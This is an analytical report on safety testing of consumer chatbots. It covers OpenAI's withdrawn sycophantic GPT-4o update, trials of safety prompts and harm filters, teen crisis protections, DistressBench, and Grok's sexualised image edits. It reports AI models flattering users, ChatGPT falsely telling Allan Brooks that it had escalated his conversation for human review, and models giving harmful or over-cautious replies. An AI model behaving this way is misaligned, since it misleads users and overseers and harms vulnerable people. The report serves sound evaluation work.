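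None of the tests that could influence the launch was designed to track sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related problems. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

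The reviewers noticed something was wrong with the update but couldn't say exactly what. OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the favourable scores and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem. User approval therefore influenced both the model and its test. A larger A/B test would have measured that approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that approval was a bad guide.

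Monitoring after the launch worked better. Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking one, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would release some updates to volunteers first, announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These commitments address the failure, particularly the testers' lack of influence, but they come from the company's own account, written within a week of the withdrawal. Outsiders could judge them better if OpenAI disclosed how often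 testers' objections have since stopped or delayed a release.

The account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed, but even a very low rate could matter at this scale. If one in a million weekly users had made a damaging decision because of the model's encouragement, that would be 500 people.

### How errors come to light and who pays for them

The three kinds of review differ in how easily anyone can find out that the reviewer was wrong.

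| | Reply to a patient | Change to software | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of an error | Low, especially if the draft leaves out a warning | High if the program crashes, low for a security hole | Low in a single conversation, higher across many |
| Time until it surfaces | Hours to never | Minutes to years | Days in the GPT-4o case |
| Who bears the cost | The patient | The company and its customers | Users and the people around them |
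| What can be undone | Little, once the patient has acted | The code, but not a leak of customers' data | The model, but not what users did on its advice |

Doctors have the least chance to learn from their mistakes. If the child with ketoacidosis goes to an emergency department across town, the doctor who approved the reply may never hear about it, and so would have no reason to read the next draft more carefully. Programmers get faster feedback from crashes and complaints. OpenAI could see a pattern within days because it had data from a huge number of conversations, while a tester who had tried a few dozen might have only an uneasy feeling.

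In all three cases, much of the harm from a missed error falls on someone other than the reviewer. The same is true when lawyers fail to check citations, but the opposing side has a strong reason to look for the error. Patients have no opponent checking the replies they receive, and most could not recognise a missing diagnosis themselves.

These differences also affect how easily human review can be studied. He and colleagues could analyse 196,212 pull requests because software companies record every change, approval and revert automatically. A clinic's records might show that a doctor approved a draft, but not whether the draft was wrong. To find out, the clinic could have a second doctor answer a random sample of the same messages without seeing the drafts, then compare the two replies and follow up with the patients. These checks would take up some of the time the drafts were meant to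 save.

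## A randomised trial of safety prompts for chatbots giving personal advice

When a clinic drafts replies with AI, a doctor sees each one before the patient does, but someone who asks ChatGPT about insomnia or a failing marriage gets the answer directly. Any safeguard there has to work without a reviewer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested one of the cheapest safeguards, a safety prompt.

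### The design

In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping, meant to help them settle on a problem. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to report how they felt and whether they had followed the advice.

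A computer assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Eight of these combined three features of the model's instructions, each of which had two versions:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | A detailed list of precautions |
| Type of advice | Anything helpful, in the manner of a good friend | Specific steps, in the manner of a counsellor or doctor |
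| Personal information | Only the problem the person chose | Also their demographics and questionnaire answers |

The design crosses the features, so everyone in the eight conditions counts towards all three comparisons. About 1,020 people had each safety prompt. The remaining 256 or so formed a control group, which talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

The detailed prompt instructed the model to give only evidence-based advice, to check for anything that would make the advice unsafe for the particular user, and to refer them to an expert or a helpline where necessary. It also instructed the model to ask follow-up questions and to summarise what the user had said. The brief prompt described the model as an expert in therapy and medicine who would keep the user safe. The trial therefore compared detailed safety instructions with brief ones, and no participant received personal advice from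 a model without any safety instructions.

### The filter behind every conversation

A filter also checked every message in all nine conditions. Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped the researchers write scoring guides for it. GPT-4 then generated about 6,700 examples of people asking for and receiving advice, deliberately ranging from harmless to severely harmful. Two experts scored each example from 0 to 4, and a third resolved differences of more than a point. The researchers used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the filter. When the filter classed a message from GPT-4o as harmful, the software discarded it and GPT-4o wrote another.

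The filter was right on 96% of 440 examples held back from training. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test left out every example with a score of 2, the middle of the scale, and the team had already removed examples on which the experts disagreed widely. When the filter had to choose among all five scores, it was right 70% of the time.

The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health. A filter trained on their scores can be consistent about what counts as harmful advice to a depressed person even though the experts often disagreed about it.

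### Few harmful messages and no visible effect of the prompt

After the trial, the researchers read the messages the filter had flagged and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these. The researchers describe checking only flagged messages, so these figures leave out any harmful ones the filter missed.

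The detailed safety prompt made no detectable difference to the rate of harmful messages. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting "has limited impact on the safety profile of LLM advice", but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. There were very few harmful messages to prevent, and the comparison prompt already told the model to keep people safe. The statistical comparison also counted every message the filter flagged, not only those that people later confirmed as potentially harmful, so false alarms could have hidden a real difference.

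The paper is also inconsistent about which statistical model fitted the flag counts better. According to the results section, it was the model that ignored the nine conditions, but in the methods section the model that distinguished them has the better score. Either way, none of the individual comparisons between conditions showed a clear difference.

Other tests have found that prompts can have large effects. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and found that a prompt about the user's age cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), an instruction to be strongly validating lowered safety scores, and several models told a user who was drinking alone in a garage how to hide the bottles from their family.

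These tests used difficult conversations in which models often fail, so a prompt had plenty of room to change the result. A prompt may still leave most of the problem in place. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that an average of 47.5% of answers still contained an error after models were explicitly told to avoid mistakes observed earlier, such as assuming facts about a patient's condition.

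### What people did with the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 59.5% for those who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that much of the advice was easy to act on. But people were about as willing to follow advice when the stakes were high, and more than 60% did so. The safety prompt made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Giving the model personal information raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%.

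People may be more cautious about following a chatbot's advice outside a trial. In Yun and Bickmore's (2025) survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 30 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they had followed the advice. Both studies rely on self-reports, and the trial's participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

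The advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition had become noticeably more depressed or anxious, with no clear difference between conditions. The trial had no group that never used a chatbot, so it can't show how many would have got worse anyway.

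### Messages blocked and injuries prevented

The filter ran in every condition, so the researchers could read each message that GPT-4o would have sent without it and count the averted outputs unusually directly. Because nobody received those messages, the trial could not measure the injuries they would have caused.

If the 22 people had followed harmful advice as readily as the others followed ordinary advice, about 17 of them would have acted on it. They might have been more sceptical, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. But harmful advice can sound reasonable, and even if we knew reliably how many people act on it, we still wouldn't know what share of those actions cause injury.

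The filter also hid any protection the safety prompt provided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of the 22 people had the brief prompt and 6 had the detailed one. The filter would have replaced the harmful messages in both groups, so comparing the groups' well-being cannot show whether the detailed prompt would have prevented injuries in a product with no filter.

Switching the filter off for half the participants would have been hard to justify, and it would have revealed little. About 11 people in that half would have seen a harmful message. Even if all 11 had become more depressed or anxious as a result, the share of people getting worse would have risen from about 7% to 8%, and a trial of this size can reliably detect only changes of about 3 percentage points or more.

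### How many people a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of people required to compare two rates:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people affected without the better safeguard, and p₂ is the share affected with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists.

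Suppose that 0.96% of people would receive a harmful message with the brief prompt, and that the detailed prompt would halve this to 0.48%. Then:

7.84 × (0.00951 + 0.00478) ÷ 0.0048² ≈ 4,900 people per arm

The trial had about a fifth of that number for each prompt, which gave it roughly a one in four chance of detecting a halving of the risk. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if a prompt prevented more than 90% of the harmful exposures. Luettgau and colleagues chose a sample size similar to those of related studies and did not calculate in advance how large a sample they needed. Their null result is therefore compatible with a prompt that has no effect and with one that halves the risk.

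The number required depends heavily on how common the outcome is:

| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With it | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in *SAFE-Teen*'s simulated conversations | 43.3% | 24.9% | 100 |
| People who would receive a harmful message | 0.96% | 0.48% | 4,900 |
| Injuries in the invented chatbot example | 30 per million | 18 per million | 2.6 million |

The figure in the first row is somewhat too low because it was calculated as if each conversation were independent. For rare harms, detecting a halving of the rate requires about 47 affected people in the less protected group, so if the harm is ten times rarer, the trial has to be ten times larger.

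Small trials with no incidents are easy to misread for the same reason. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave 81 adults a version of the Woebot mental health app that used a language model with several safeguards. There were no serious adverse events over the two weeks. The researchers, who worked for the app's maker, reviewed all 2,207 generated messages and found none that broke the safety rules.

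But zero serious events among 81 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. And if harmful messages were as rare as the 0.09% in the government trial, the chance of seeing none in 2,207 would be about 14%, even without safeguards. Campellone and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory and not designed to detect statistical differences. Their rules also missed some things a clinician might object to. When one user said only that they were hungover, the app replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

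### Longer use and other kinds of harm

A single 20-minute conversation gives people limited exposure to the model, and the published rates imply roughly 11 messages from it per person. If each message independently had a 0.09% chance of being potentially harmful, someone who received 1,000 messages would have about a 59% chance of seeing at least one such message. The risk is probably concentrated in certain conversations, so the chance for individual heavy users would range from much lower to much higher than 59%.

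The researchers deliberately studied the general population instead of people in crisis. They also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support, both more prominently than many products do. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who are suicidal or who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

The trial also used an old model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it did not test the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Current models may give harmful advice less often, in which case a trial of a safety prompt would have to be even larger.

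Messages that look acceptable individually may also cause harm. Stanford (2026) summarises research in which chatbots often took the user's side in personal disputes, even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. People who received this advice became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable chatbot. A filter for dangerous advice could pass every message in such a conversation.

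### Good answers and poor decisions in the Oxford trial

Preventing bad answers is not enough if people can't use good ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. One scenario described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

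Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers:

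| Stage | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people using chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases. The control group, relying on their usual methods, did about the same, so the chatbots left people no worse off on this measure, although the University of Oxford warned of "potentially dangerous advice" in its announcement.

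Some of the loss occurred because people didn't know what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models' answers were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Web search did not solve these problems, since users of Command R+, which searches the web before it answers, did no better than the others.

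Ordinary testing would have missed most of this. The models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Simulation can cheaply supply the thousands of conversations needed to study rare outputs, but it may be a poor substitute for finding out what people do next.

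The participants' lack of medical knowledge probably mattered. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

The Oxford data are from August to October 2024, and newer evidence comes mainly from tests without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the tests' exam-like format.

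The detailed prompt in the government trial addressed several problems that the Oxford researchers found. It told the model to collect relevant history, ask follow-up questions and check that it had understood. Counting harmful messages could not show whether these instructions helped people make better decisions, but repeating the Oxford trial with and without the prompt could. The trial would not have to be enormous, because wrong decisions are common. Detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in correct choices of care would take about 390 people per arm.

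## Teen and crisis protections in ChatGPT and other chatbots

The advice trial excluded people in crisis. Chatbot companies have built separate protections for them and for teenagers, most of which are meant to connect people in danger with human help.

### The protections

In a crisis referral, the chatbot gives the user a helpline number, such as 988 in the US, or tells them to see a doctor. This depends on distress detection, in which the model or a separate filter detects signs that someone may be suicidal or losing touch with reality. People often express these states indirectly.

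On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds stricter settings for teenagers. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, it is a collection of instructions, filters and interface features rather than a separate app or model, and OpenAI switches it on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families. Because users may lie about their age when they sign up, OpenAI's software also estimates it from signs such as the topics they discuss and the time of day they chat.

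Parents can also receive alerts through the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm and violence, and have covered eating disorders since 10 September 2026. They go only to a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, and the teenager can remove the link at any time. Before it tested the new mode, the institute warned in *what we still need to know about the new chatgpt for teens* that parental controls do little for most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

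### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these were roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates measure how common distress is among users, not how often ChatGPT causes it. Many of these people would have been in the same state without a chatbot, and talking to one may have helped some of them.

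OpenAI also announced that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company made this estimate itself, using guides to good and bad replies that it had written with clinicians' help. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists recruited by OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

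A 65% cut in bad replies is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean a fall from 20% of suicidal conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, 84,000 bad replies a week would remain in the first case and 8,400 in the second. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide, OpenAI's automated grader scored the new version as acceptable 91% of the time, up from 77%, but ordinary conversations are probably easier.

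### What changed for teenagers

The institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts before the launch, between 13 July and 17 August 2026, and repeated the same prompts after it, between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, split about evenly. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

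Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play before and after the launch, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for eating less. Clinical reviewers judged much of its mental health advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

Other protections failed. One tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking, and ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. For seven days, testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds said they were 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. A 13-year-old with an adult account can therefore go at least a week without the full protections, though the accounts might have switched after the test ended.

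Some crisis referrals got worse. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
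| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The institute stresses in its summary that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The share of warranted referrals made was 77% before the launch and 74% after it, a difference of about six replies that could easily be chance. The number of replies naming a hotline fell by about 20, which is less likely to be chance. The drop was largest for depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. The share also fell for suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%, but rose for substance use, from 4% to 58%.

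Shorter replies may explain part of the decline, since they were about half as long after the launch and had less room for a phone number. The share of replies to these prompts that included a question also fell, from nearly all to 13%. Before the launch, these questions were often safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint.

OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the comparison can't show that the teen mode caused any of this. The institute did not measure how consistently its graders scored the replies.

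It also sets a demanding pass mark for the most severe harms, expecting a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures (*How we conduct AI risk assessments*). In the ChatGPT audit, it counted a disclosure as detected only if the reply offered a resource, and a trusted adult did not qualify as one. A reply that recognised the danger and urged a child to tell her mother immediately would therefore count as a miss.

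Chatbots can refer users to crisis resources too often. The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. A teenager who sees a hotline number after every question about concentrating in class may ignore it in a crisis.

### The test of parental alerts

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They then played four characters, including a 14-year-old who repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert, although all contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

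Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce some alerts. Before the launch, 990 prompts on one account led to two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts on another account led to two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Alerts may have become faster, but four are too few to be sure.

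How often a parent hears about a crisis in time to act matters more than the number of alerts per prompt, which is the comparison in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but parents would not want 251 alerts. The test with new accounts comes closer to measuring how often parents hear in time.

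OpenAI objected that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Before linking the accounts, the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult, and this check can take several hours. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked.

The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. It did not say how many, but even five would be informative. If alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting none in five independent attempts would be about 3%.

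The evidence is weaker for the institute's explanation that alerts depend on an account's history and not on the severity of a message. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they were also paid accounts and had probably been linked for much longer than the new accounts. Any of these differences could explain the alerts.

Counting a missing alert as a failure also assumes that telling the parent would help. The 14-year-old character lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, so an alert might have put her in more danger. Alerts could also discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, or push them to one that doesn't tell their parents. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers, told NPR that they used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers" (quoted in SmarterArticles,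 *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026).

### How OpenAI and its auditors can both be right

OpenAI also disputed the institute's finding that referrals decreased. It told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the audit period.

Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI counted displays and the institute calculated a rate, because a count can rise while the rate falls. For example, if conversations about a crisis rose 50% at the start of the school year while the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, ChatGPT would still display slightly more hotline numbers.

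Even two rates could move in opposite directions, because teenagers and testers ask about topics in different proportions. If real users asked mostly about drugs, where hotline referrals rose sharply, the rate across all of ChatGPT could go up while the audit's average went down. Showing hotlines to people who don't need them, such as those asking about ADHD, could also add to OpenAI's total.

OpenAI and the auditors also judge replies by different standards. OpenAI's guides describe what it wants the model to do, while the auditors checked whether replies included particular resources. Advice to a depressed 13-year-old to talk to her mother and see the school nurse might meet one standard but not the other.

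The audit's prompts stayed the same, so a change in the results reflects either a change in the product or chance, but nobody knows how well the prompts represent real teenagers. OpenAI can see what real teenagers ask, but it has not published data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. Releasing the share of crisis conversations that led to a referral, by topic and month, could settle much of this dispute.

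### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Like ChatGPT, some other chatbots recognise distress more reliably than they refer people to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported this result from unpublished research. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers.

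Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they approved a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis service, and weighted each item by its importance. Three AI models judged the replies of 25 chatbot models by majority vote. Their verdicts matched clinicians' labels slightly more closely than the clinicians' labels matched one another.

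The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%. The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help:

| Criterion | Median model's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% |
| Directing the user to suitable help | 70.3% |
| De-escalating the situation | 46.0% |

A test that checks only whether a model says something harmful would miss most of these shortcomings, and it would count an empty response as safe. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

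The study's best-known figure is that models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route amount to about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, misread the 35.3% figure as meaning that the models did not direct the user to a hotline.

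That 2% excludes the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model did not fully recognise the crisis. Some of those failures may be technicalities, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the distress explicitly. Longer replies also tended to meet more criteria, so the benchmark may partly reward length. It is unclear whether someone in acute distress would finish a 700-word answer.

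Most of the multi-turn conversations had only three user messages, and risk may be harder to spot when it builds up slowly. The company Mpathic tested six models on suicide and eating disorders by having clinicians role-play conversations with them. Those in the suicide test ran for 10 to 15 turns. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

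### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month, ending in May 2025, shortly after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. By the end, ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

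Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ran ChatGPT's messages to a user named Brooks through tools that OpenAI had helped develop to detect unhealthy patterns in conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, the tools flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was special.

Adler ran these tools afterwards, so the results show that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not that anyone at the company saw a warning at the time. It would also help to know how often the tools flag harmless conversations, since chatbots often agree with people. But a pattern that persisted for several weeks should have been easier to distinguish from ordinary friendliness than any single message.

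Brooks eventually realised what had happened and tried to report it. ChatGPT falsely told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the next gave general advice about the model's mistakes. Although he had recognized the harm himself and reported it, he saw no sign that his report had reached anyone who could act on it.

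One case can't establish how common such failures are, and OpenAI has since changed its models. But the case shows that a detection tool protects users only if a flag triggers a response, such as a different reply, a break in the conversation or a call from a trained person. The institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers take such steps, and that an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

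### From a referral to a person's safety

None of these tests measures self-harm. The institute's testers were adults posing as teenagers, clinicians wrote the users' messages in DistressBench, and OpenAI's figures describe conversations, not what people did afterwards. Rein and colleagues state that they do not claim their scores correlate with real-world harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots found that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

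A referral can prevent an injury only if the person contacts the service, gets through and is safer as a result. There is little direct evidence on these steps. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that counsels people by text message, has said it is uncertain who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handover works.

The disputed percentages matter more if a larger share of people contact a hotline after seeing its number. If one in 20 did, to use an invented figure, raising the referral rate from 23% back to 33% would lead to one extra contact for every 200 conversations. If half did, it would lead to ten. Some of these people would have found the number anyway.

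Neither chatbot companies nor crisis services can easily find out alone how many people call a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion. A company can record that someone tapped a link, but not that they rang the number from another phone. The crisis service learns that a chatbot suggested the call only if its counsellors ask.

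## Restrictions on Grok's image editing in January 2026

Outsiders can rarely see what a chatbot tells its users, so they rely on test accounts or on figures the company publishes. One version of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception. Users of the social network X can tag the account @Grok, which replies publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it in large numbers to alter photos of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Researchers could count the resulting images before and after the company restricted the tool.

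These counts come closer to measuring harm than most counts of outputs, because a fake intimate image can hurt the person in it as soon as other people see it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to someone else's post, so the altered picture often appeared directly beneath the original. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation.

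### Two restrictions on one day

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, which sends users to Grok's own website |
| 28 December | X and xAI start investigating, and @Grok posts an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits @Grok's image tools to paying users, and xAI blocks requests to @Grok for sexualised deepfakes |
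| 12 January | The UK's online safety regulator opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the other versions of Grok, and X announces technical measures |

Some accounts date the paywall to 9 January and the announcement to 15 January, probably because of time zones.

The 8 January date for the block comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. xAI told the regulator that it had stopped @Grok from answering such requests six days before X's announcement, so the date of the announcement is not the date the safeguard began.

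People can also use Grok privately, through a chat window built into X or through xAI's separate app and website. Other people cannot see an image made in either place unless the user shares it.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues obtained image counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold increase.

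Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The largest estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit that Musk had sued over earlier research on hate speech. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

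| Source | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Realistic pictures of people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

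With a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the 65% by less than a percentage point either way. The centre's definition matters far more, because it covers an ordinary photo of someone in a swimsuit. Its researchers also did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell how many of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

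Sources can also get the units wrong when they repeat a figure. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. The Canadian regulator cites press reports of more than 6,000 an hour. If both refer to the same research, the hourly figure is much more plausible, since the centre's estimate works out at about 11,000 an hour.

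Complaints would have revealed only a tiny part of this. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. If 1% of the 3 million images had come from Canada, that would have been 30,000. Many of those would not have met X's stricter criteria for removal, but the gap is still large.

### A falling share and a falling count

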